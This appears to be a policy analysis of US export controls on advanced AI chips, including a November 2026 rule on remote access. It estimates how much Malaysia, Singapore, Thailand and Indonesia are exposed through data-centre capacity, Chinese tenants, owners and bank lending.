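# How countries respond to US chip export controls: exposure, regulatory capacity and regional coordination

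## What the US chip rules require of other countries

Export controls are laws by which a government decides which goods may leave its territory and who may have them afterwards. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to keep China from obtaining the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of those chips are in data centres in third countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, so American law applies to machines abroad that foreign companies own and sometimes rent to Chinese customers. Some of those countries' governments have introduced permits of their own, some have policed their companies, and some have done little. Any judgment of these responses depends on what American law requires, and of whom. Roughly, the law places many requirements on companies but formally none on governments, although the United States now threatens governments as well.

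The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS controls a chip once its computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP), passes a threshold. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, times the bit length of each operation (how many binary digits the numbers have). The main threshold in the 2023 rules is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Because the formula multiplies by bit length, a chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same TPP for both.

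### How American law follows a chip abroad

Exports, re-exports and in-country transfers can all need a BIS licence. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a single foreign country, such as when a Malaysian company hands its servers to another Malaysian company. In-country transfers are the hardest for a host government to monitor because the goods don't cross a border or pass through customs.

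American-made goods stay under US export controls wherever they go. But most AI chips are made abroad, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and has them made largely in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip meets that test. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further rules of this type. A chip sent from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre can therefore need US permission to be moved again, even if it has never entered the United States.

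Two more terms determine who needs a licence. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of an ownership chain, and for many rules its headquarters matter more than the location of the subsidiary that takes delivery. Country Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Hong Kong; BIS usually adds Macau by name. For these purposes, a Singapore-registered company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing is treated much like a company in Beijing.

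### Diversion and remote access

Diversion means moving controlled chips to a user or place for which BIS has given no licence. If a trader tells the exporter that a batch of servers is for a data centre in Johor and then ships them to Shenzhen, that is an unlicensed re-export, which violates US law wherever the trader lives. Diversion can also happen without the servers leaving Johor, if the trader delivers them to a Chinese company's subsidiary there.

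With remote access, a Chinese company rents computing power in Johor, sends its data and programs over the internet, and gets the results back. The chips never move or change owner. This was lawful for most of the period since 2022, because the export regulations covered goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a server receives none of them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this reasoning to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing fell outside the regulations. BIS reaffirmed that in 2014. It also concluded that letting a foreigner use a program hosted on an American server was not an export, so long as the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

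In May 2025, BIS warned that a chip supplier might need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would train AI models for Chinese parties for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Chinese parties could still rent computing power for ordinary commercial purposes.

So a company that could not legally buy ten thousand controlled chips could legally rent them in a neighbouring country. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' Select Committee on the CCP, described such gaps in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as loopholes that China had used for years. The word "loophole" is fair if the purpose of the controls was to deny China computing power, but it also implies that the renting was legal. A host government that allowed Chinese tenants into its data centres before November 2026 was, for the most part, allowing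 something that American law also allowed, so it is unfair to count those tenants as evidence of lax enforcement.

Some in Congress wanted to amend the 2018 export control law itself. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2683*, in the version the House passed, would add "remote access" to the law alongside in-country transfer. It would also require the Commerce Secretary to brief Congress on the security risk and on the economic effects of any rule made under the new power. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), foreign entities would need a BIS licence to reach controlled items through a cloud network or similar system. The bill suggests that the 2018 law did not plainly cover remote access, but this is weak evidence because legislators often spell out powers that an agency already has.

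### The rules from October 2022 to May 2026

The October 2022 controls required a licence to export advanced chips, and the machines for making them, to China. Whether a chip needed a licence depended on its processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by legally selling Chinese customers versions of its chips that had slower links but kept most of the computing power.

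A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and a measure of computing power per unit of chip area. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) presents the changes as an effort to close loopholes in the earlier rules. Two of these changes mattered most for third countries. BIS extended the licence requirement to more destinations, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia, from which it feared chips would be diverted. From 17 November 2023 it also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Before that date a Chinese firm could often buy the chips through its Singapore subsidiary. Malaysia,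 Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not among the added destinations, so their own companies could still buy them without a licence.

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025, which sorted all countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips more or less freely, while arms-embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. All other countries, including those in Southeast Asia that were not under embargo, would face national ceilings on imported computing power, though trusted companies would have ways to exceed them. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

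The replacement took eighteen months. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring licences for AI chips bound for Malaysia and Thailand, to prevent smuggling to China. The department did not issue the rule then, but both governments learned from the report that Washington was considering restrictions that named them. In January 2026 the US eased its policy on China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for sales to China of some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, on condition that sellers check their customers, including for remote access by others. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026), the US increasingly used export controls in this period as a general tool of foreign policy, where they had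 once served mainly national security. Companies and governments in Southeast Asia had to plan without knowing which rule would come next.

They also had to plan without being sure which existing rules still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement on Chinese-owned buyers from one section of the regulations to another. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies asked whether that requirement still applied after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that a seller needs a licence whenever the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the buyer is somewhere else. BIS presented this as clarifying a duty dating from November 2023.

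The guidance was stricter about future deliveries than past ones. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), another law firm's account, notes that it covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. But data centres that may have received chips without a necessary licence did not have to stop using, storing or servicing them "until further notice". In June the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance applied to servers and other products containing the chips, as well as the chips themselves. The guidance did not cover renting, so in the summer of 2026 a Chinese company in Johor that needed an American licence to take delivery of an H100 could still rent time on a thousand of them.

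### The November 2026 rule: remote access

BIS closed most of that gap with an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency collects comments and may still amend it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026. Some press reports gave the starting date as 90 days later, confusing it with a deadline in the rule. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI", which has replaced "artificial intelligence" in federal documents under an executive order.

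According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This appears to be unusual, since Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. The officials who answer a foreign ministry's questions about the rule may therefore not be the ones who drafted it.

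The provision with the widest reach covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a firm with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS has set "significant" at more than 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate, or roughly 760 H100s, which is a modest installation by current standards. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. Indirect access also counts, so the rule still applies if a Chinese customer uses the data centre through a reseller. BIS will decide applications case by case, so these exports are not banned outright.

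Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's reading of the full text, brings out several details that a data-centre operator could easily miss:

- The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, that is, sites networked so as to share work and copy data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay under the line just by spreading a Chinese customer over three connected buildings.
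- The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American content (the *de minimis* rule) does not apply. Building a controlled chip into a locally assembled server does not release it.
- A change of use counts. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later signs up a large Chinese one, it needs a licence at that point, whether or not it was party to the original sale.

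The clause on changes of use extends the controls furthest. Formally, BIS regulates the movement of chips toward a certain use, not remote access itself. But its definition of in-country transfer covers a change of use as well as a change of user, so the rules can apply when an operator signs a new tenant, even though no chips move. In practice, this comes close to requiring a licence for the service.

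BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because it judged that these do not pose the same security threat. Several of the biggest Chinese technology companies run such systems for customers outside China, so the exception could cover substantial demand. It is hard to verify because it depends on what the chips are used for, and the same servers can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another. An operator that relies on the exception has to know something about its tenants' workloads, but colocation businesses, which rent out space and power to tenants who run their own machines, normally do not.

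A data centre that was already supplying a significant volume of computing power to such customers before publication must obtain a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". On a plain reading, the operator must have the licence by then, and a pending application would not be enough. BIS is threatening to cut the operator off from new chips, which is serious for a business that must replace its hardware every few years, even if its existing machines can keep running.

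### The licence requirement for five countries

The other main part of the rule applies by destination, regardless of who the tenants are. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them inside those countries, now needs a licence. BIS says in its summary that the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but a few pages later it makes the stronger claim that the risk is "unacceptable".

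Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting. Stan says the reports are monthly, and Morrison Foerster says that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. The exemption depends on which company receives or uses the chips, not on who sells them. An American cloud company expanding in Johor can therefore keep importing servers without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor with no Chinese customers needs one for the same servers. Officials in the five countries may reasonably see this as a commercial advantage for American firms, whatever BIS intended.

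A data centre can fall under either requirement or both. The combinations below are for a data centre in Malaysia that is buying new chips.

| Who buys and uses the chips | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| US-headquartered operator, no large Chinese customers | No, but reports are due | No |
| US-headquartered operator, large Chinese customer | No, but reports are due | Yes |
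| Malaysian operator, local customers only | Yes | No |
| Malaysian operator, large Chinese customer | Yes | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company, for its own use | Yes, on top of the ownership requirement in force since November 2023 | The ownership requirement already applies |

"Large" means above 12,000,000 TPP. The "yes" in the right-hand column would be "no" for a customer that runs only commercial recommender systems.

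The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, emphasises how much discretion the rule gives the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to decide which buyers warrant more safeguards. Countries outside the list therefore have a reason to care about their records. The five countries on it have a reason to ask how they can be removed, but BIS gives no criteria for removal in its summary.

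The rules also affect chip designers, which matters to countries that hope to move from hosting chips to designing them. Under an earlier rule, factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that a chip is a controlled data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. BIS now allows fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips. A manufacturer may therefore ask a start-up in Penang or Singapore for more proof than before, even for a chip unrelated to AI. The new rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

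### The dispute over earlier deployments

BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". But the rule also contains statements about the legal status of AI data centres that Chinese companies were already using remotely, and Morrison Foerster call these statements "significant but contestable". Large sums depend on whether the statements are correct. If the earlier arrangements were lawful, the operators face only a change of rules, but if some were violations all along, the operators, and perhaps their suppliers and lenders, have a liability going back years.

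The evidence favours the operators on the general question. BIS had twice stated in writing that cloud computing fell outside the regulations, and Wiley Rein conclude that before November 2026 US controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the chips could not be exported. The 90-day period also supports this view, since an agency does not usually invite people to seek licences for conduct it regards as already illegal. It can do so, however, and the May 2026 guidance was similarly lenient about chips that should have had a licence.

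The answer is less clear when a rental closely resembles possession. Suppose an operator buys a cluster to one Chinese customer's specification, houses it in a separate hall, and lets that customer's engineers run it alone for the hardware's whole life. The operator would call this a cloud service, but a prosecutor could call it an in-country transfer to a company with a Chinese parent, which has needed a licence since November 2023. The 2009 and 2014 opinions do not obviously settle such a case, and these contracts probably vary too much for one answer to fit them all. A government that wants to know how exposed its data centres are to past liability would have to look at the contracts.

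### What falls on companies and what falls on governments

All the duties described so far fall on companies and individuals. Exporters must apply for licences. Data centres, foundries and exporters must carry out what BIS calls "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership by anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Anyone who breaks the rules risks fines, prosecution if American authorities can reach them, or being put on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence.

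US law does not require foreign governments, including those of Malaysia and Thailand, to pass a permit system, inspect data centres, share customs records or take any other action on the November rule. A breach of American re-export rules does not automatically break local law either. That depends on the country's own strategic trade control law, which governs trade in goods with military uses.

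BIS nevertheless expects something, and it has attached a price to disappointment. It states in the summary of the rule that Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider a range of consequences. They differ a great deal in weight:

- New licence requirements for advanced chips. The five listed countries have these already, so this threat is mainly for everyone else.
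- A lower standing in the US export control system. Depending on how far the downgrade went, companies could need licences for many goods besides AI chips.
- Import restrictions. These would fall on what the country sells to the United States, and so on manufacturers and farmers with no connection to data centres. For an export economy this is the heaviest item on the list.
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved in the evasion. These hit firms, and the state only indirectly.

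BIS has committed only to "consider" these measures, and the summary does not define tolerating evasion. The term could cover any government that lacks the laws or inspectors to find evasion, which would put a poor country with honest officials at risk. It could also be read more leniently, to cover only governments that know of specific cases and ignore them. That reading would protect the poor country, but it might also protect a richer one that deliberately avoided finding out. American officials choose the reading, and they can apply different ones to different countries.

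One reason the United States presses other governments is that its officials cannot enter a warehouse in Johor or demand a tenant list in Batam without the host government's consent. The host state controls the company register, customs declarations, electricity bills and the power to search. BIS can refuse a licence on its own, but it needs local help to check whether a licensed chip is still at its recorded location.

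The rule is interim, so foreign governments and companies can still try to influence it by submitting formal comments until 19 January 2027, about four weeks before existing services need their licences. Much of the text is unclear, including what counts as tolerating evasion and how a listed country can get off the list.

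## Measuring a country's exposure

A country's exposure is what it stands to lose if advanced chips stop arriving, or if China-linked tenants and investors leave. Governments need to estimate it before they choose a response, because under the same permit system one country could lose a few customers and its neighbour a third of an industry. The estimate has four parts: the chips that data centres import, and the data centres' tenants, owners and lenders.

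These parts overlap, so adding them up would count some data centres more than once. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which belongs to the American private equity firm Bain Capital and has sites in Malaysia that serve ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Those sites would count under owners, tenants and lenders.

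### Live, planned and approved capacity

The industry measures data centres in megawatts (MW), the electrical power they can supply to the computers inside. Live capacity is already running. Planned capacity can be under construction or only announced. Approved capacity has a government agency's permission, but the developer may never build it. Mixing the three is the most serious error in measuring exposure, because it can change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

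In Malaysia, for example, measured exposure depends on which capacity figure is used. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1,400 MW of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). In the same month, the investment minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters that Malaysia's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). That figure can't be live capacity, because *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the total for the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China at about 15,000 MW at the end of 2026. It probably describes the electricity that operators have reserved for sites they may fill over many years. If 700 MW serves Chinese customers, the China-linked share is 50% of the 1,400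 MW total and 3% of the 23,500 MW total.

Counts of data centres have the same problem, because they depend on whether planned and approved projects are included. At the end of 2024, the Malaysian state of Johor had 12 working data centres with 369.9 MW of capacity and another 28 planned with 898.7 MW, according to Knight Frank, a property consultancy cited in DealStreetAsia's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access*. By mid-2025 the state also had 42 approved projects. An official could truthfully have given the size of Johor's industry as 12, 40 or 42 within a few months.

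### Chip supply

A country needs to know how many chips its data centres must import and how many of those chips now need a US licence. In the five listed countries, even a local operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence, so the China-linked share of capacity understates how much of the industry depends on US licences.

Customs records are the main source for measuring exposure. Thailand recorded a historic current-account deficit in October 2026 as data-centre imports surged, according to a headline in Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Southeast Asian trade data with company records and Chinese government records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. One route is direct purchases by Chinese universities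 and research institutes, where it found at least 56 chips worth $1.7 million over about half a year. The method can find particular deals, but 56 chips is a very small number and not an estimate of the total flow.

Customs records usually give the value of servers, not the number or model of the chips inside, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in computing power. Import totals may also include servers that were later re-exported. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, so it also lacks a ready list of importers.

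Analysts sometimes estimate the number of chips from megawatts of data-centre capacity to fill the gap. A server with eight Nvidia H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so roughly 760 H100s, the number at which the remote-access rule begins to apply, need about 1 megawatt. This conversion works for a hall full of AI servers, but it gives far too high a number for a whole country, where much of the capacity runs websites, storage and office software.

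### Tenants

Tenants are the hardest part of a country's exposure to measure. In Southeast Asia, the owner of a data centre is usually not its user. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, estimates that colocation businesses, which rent space to tenants, hold 84% of the region's data-centre capacity, and that companies built the other 16% for their own use. In the United States, the self-built share of live capacity was 48% in June 2026.

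With colocation, there can be several companies between a data centre's owner and the user of its chips. The British firm Nscale will give the Chinese company Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Each GB300 is considerably more powerful than an H100, so the deal is far above the licence threshold. Yet a list of data centre owners or operators in Indonesia would not show Tencent's involvement.

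Teoh reports that Malaysian regulations don't require data centres to disclose their end users. Company accounts are also of limited use for measuring exposure. Everlyn and colleagues note that the biggest tenant in China's data-centre market files no annual report with American regulators, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. They found published estimates of China's domestic capacity that differed by a factor of fifteen.

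Nvidia may know more about its cloud partners' customers than host governments do. It requires the partners to share some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes this limit as a 51% quota for non-Chinese business. The cap applies to each partner, so a government can't use it to work out what share of the country's capacity has Chinese users.

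*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) gives the best available estimates of China-linked data center capacity. They cover Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, four members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the base case, which uses known owners and tenants, 32% of live capacity is China-linked. The share rises to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, the China-linked share is above 45%.

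She gives no separate figures for Singapore and Indonesia, but if the 45% comes from the base case, as it appears to, their combined share must be below 32%. Her Malaysian figure also fits the industry's estimate of about half. However, she describes the 32% as a share of "live capacity" and the 63% as a share of "total data center capacity". If the second total includes unbuilt sites, the two percentages don't form a single range.

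#### How disclosure narrows the range

Suppose a country has 1,000 MW of live capacity. It knows that 320 MW is China-linked and that 370 MW is not, but it doesn't know who uses the remaining 310 MW.

- The lower bound treats all the unknown capacity as non-Chinese: 320 ÷ 1,000 = 32%.
- The upper bound treats all of it as Chinese: (320 + 310) ÷ 1,000 = 63%.

The gap between the bounds is 31 percentage points, which is the unknown share (310 ÷ 1,000). Every megawatt whose tenant the country identifies narrows the gap by the same amount, either by raising the lower bound if the tenant is Chinese or by reducing the upper bound if it is not.

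| Situation | Known China-linked (MW) | Known not China-linked (MW) | Unknown (MW) | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 320 | 370 | 310 | 32% | 63% |
| Tenants of 200 MW disclosed, 50 MW of it Chinese | 370 | 520 | 110 | 37% | 48% |
| The other 110 MW disclosed, 30 MW of it Chinese | 400 | 600 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Starting point plus 2,000 MW approved but without tenants | 320 | 370 | 2,310 | 11% | 88% |

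The last row includes approved projects in the live total, which makes the range almost useless even though no data centre has changed owners and no tenant has moved.

The Chinese share among known tenants is 320 ÷ 690, or about 46%, but this could easily be too low for all tenants because those with something to hide are less likely to be known. Unlike compulsory disclosure, voluntary disclosure makes this bias worse. If only the non-Chinese tenants come forward, the upper bound falls while the lower bound stays at 32%, and the tenants who remain silent are more likely to be Chinese than before.

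The China-linked share is also larger than the share a country will lose, because some Chinese tenants will get licences, some use less than the threshold, and some run the recommender systems that the rule exempts. People in the industry told Mustaffa that Malaysia's exposure varies because its data centres also host social media and online shopping.

### How much computing power China rents abroad

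Estimates of Chinese demand offer a rough check on the capacity figures. *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power by renting remote access to chips abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips. Garcia Herrero gives the institute's figure for rented computing as 23%. The institute expected China's total computing power to grow from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and rented computing to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, or 32% of the total. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) gives the same growth in rented computing.

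The 2027 projection extends earlier trends, so it measures what the November rule puts at risk and does not forecast what will happen under the rule.

About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand falls on Southeast Asia, according to Garcia Herrero. That would be somewhat under 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. That many H100s would need roughly 850 MW, though newer chips would need less. The industry's estimate for Malaysia alone implies about 700 MW serving Chinese customers. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, which is mildly reassuring.

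The true figure could still be very different. In May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* started from the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents held by the main American cloud companies, allowed for what American AI labs rent, and concluded that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million. The cloud companies don't publish the number, if they track it at all. The institute's 1 million is near the bottom of that range, so officials should treat it as a cautious estimate.

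### Owners

Company registers, stock-exchange filings and sale announcements help identify owners, although private funds disclose little. The most common mistake is to classify owners by where they are registered. Another is to call an owner Chinese because its tenants are Chinese.

The two largest operators, Bridge and DayOne, show how hard it is to classify operators by country. Garcia Herrero counts both as China-linked and finds that together they hold 35% of the capacity of the region's ten largest operators. Their main tie to China is their customer ByteDance, and both would be in serious trouble if it left. Under a strict ownership test, however, Bridge would count as American. DayOne's classification would depend on who now holds its shares. It began as the overseas business of GDS Holdings, one of China's largest data-centre companies, which reduced its stake and spun the business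 off in January 2025 with headquarters in Singapore.

US private equity firms own four of the ten largest data centre operators and are considering selling all four. Foreign ownership reduces the host country's share of any losses. If a US-owned data centre in Johor loses half its value, much of the loss falls on US investors. Malaysia bears the losses to local shareholders, builders, power companies and banks, as well as the lost tax revenue. The published figures don't separate these domestic losses from those of foreign investors, as a measure of national exposure should.

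### Lenders

Large data centres usually borrow through syndicated loans, which several banks share. Garcia Herrero counts $48 billion of these loans to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023. ASEAN banks provided 31%, European banks 19% and Chinese banks 12%, and the rest came from other or unidentified lenders. Chinese and ASEAN banks lent only $3.6 billion to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from Chinese owners and tenants. That is 7.5% of all the loans, although at least 32% of the region's capacity is China-linked. She attributes the small number to scarce data, so it does not show that banks are safe.

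Some of the risk is also in loans to data-centre tenants. ByteDance borrowed $29.6 billion in September 2026, after first seeking $20 billion, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026). Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion of it, or 64%. ByteDance reportedly wanted the money for data centres in Southeast Asia, but no list of data-centre loans would include the loan.

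The totals also vary with the database and the region. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) cites the data firm Dealogic, which counts $36.9 billion of borrowing for data centres in Asia-Pacific from January to 2 December 2026, up 45% on 2025. Bloomberg's data, cited in الاقتصادية's *باركليز* (2026), gave only $15 billion for the year to the start of September. Three more months can hardly explain all of the difference. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) gives Bloomberg's later total of $49 billion since 2023 as the figure for Asia-Pacific, but CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) gives it as the figure for Southeast Asia.

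Syndicated loan totals may also include money that borrowers have not yet drawn, and they leave out loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. A central bank can get much of the missing information by asking the banks it supervises what they have lent, to whom, and how much each borrower has drawn.

### What the figures show for each country

Malaysia publishes the most data. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026 (RM123.5 billion across 86 projects), up from 0.4% (RM1.25 billion) in 2021. In the first half of 2026 the share was 43.9% (RM95.8 billion). Unless the first-half figures were later revised, only about RM28 billion was approved in the third quarter, roughly a fifth of that quarter's total. This drop came before the November rule, and a few large projects can change the share a lot.

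The United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia over those nine months, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. These amounts appear to cover the whole economy, so they can't show who invested in the data centres. Singapore's share may include money from companies whose parent firms are based elsewhere.

The other three countries have only scattered figures, and few of them measure the same thing.

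| Country | China-linked share of capacity | Other figures | What they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Above 45% | 1,400 MW; RM123.5 billion in nine months | Existing capacity; approved investment |
| Thailand | Above 45% | THB842 billion ($24.8 billion) TikTok project | Approved investment |
| Singapore | No separate estimate | 300 MW of new capacity released | Permission to build |
| Indonesia | No separate estimate | Up to $3.1 billion loan to Zankore; 6,000 chips for Tencent | Undrawn loan; rental deal |

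Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026), the source for the Thai project, also reports that the cloud businesses of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have set up AI sites in Thailand. Singapore stopped approving new data centres for about three years, until January 2022, because it was short of power and water. It probably has less to lose than Malaysia in data centre buildings but more in finance, because its banks lend across the region and several operators have their headquarters there.

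### The first effects on finance and shipments

Banks began to hesitate before the rule took effect. By 13 November bankers were telling Teoh that about half of financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. The US government was about to act, and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, was under scrutiny over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose group is an Nvidia cloud partner, lost about an eighth of its market value, RM5.5 billion, that week as investors tried to guess how much business it did with Megaspeed.

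American banks had their own reasons for caution. JPMorgan and Citigroup had helped lend $2.8 billion in 2025 to an operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to Campbell in *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that by 18 November the same two banks had added terms on US chip exports to Bridge's new loan. Credit was also tightening for reasons unrelated to export controls, so not every delayed loan can be blamed on the rule. In September, bankers at Barclays had warned that Asian data-centre borrowing was pushing banks to their limits.

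After 19 November the delays spread. These are the loans that press reports identified by early December.

| Borrower and site | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, partly Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Delayed syndication and sought stricter terms |
| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | None named | Asked about licences; syndication stalled |
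| PaleBlueDot, South Korea | About $600 million | Xiaohongshu | Asked whether the site needs a licence |
| Aolani, based in Singapore | $480 million | None named | Asked further questions |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | A private credit fund withdrew |

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) says that Bloomberg's total for Bridge, Aolani, Digital Halo and GMI Cloud was $7.8 billion, and that Bloomberg reported no cancelled deals. Bridge accounts for 85% of the total, so a single decision about it could change the total substantially. The South Korean case suggests that countries outside the list of five are also exposed. Deals in Japan are under review too, and ByteDance's data centres in Finland may fall under the rule.

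Lenders may now ask borrowers to produce a US licence before they draw money to buy chips, and may cancel a signed loan if the licence doesn't come. A lawyer told AsiaOne that an operator could then lose its main customer and still owe money for reserved electricity, construction and interest. Bankers in the same article described the change as caution, not a retreat. Data-centre loans still pay well, and Nvidia has offered guarantees to help some customers borrow.

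Nvidia also told manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times report of 26 November in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources weren't sure whether the halt was temporary, but an industry insider told Yicai Global two days later that it was. Even a short halt affects operators with no Chinese customers, so chip supply needs its own measure.

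Some investors also changed their plans. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has reportedly supplied Nvidia computing to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. DayOne paused its plan to list in the US, and bidders including the investment firm Blackstone may reduce their offers for a group of Asia-Pacific data centres, according to CFi.CN.

### How much may never be built

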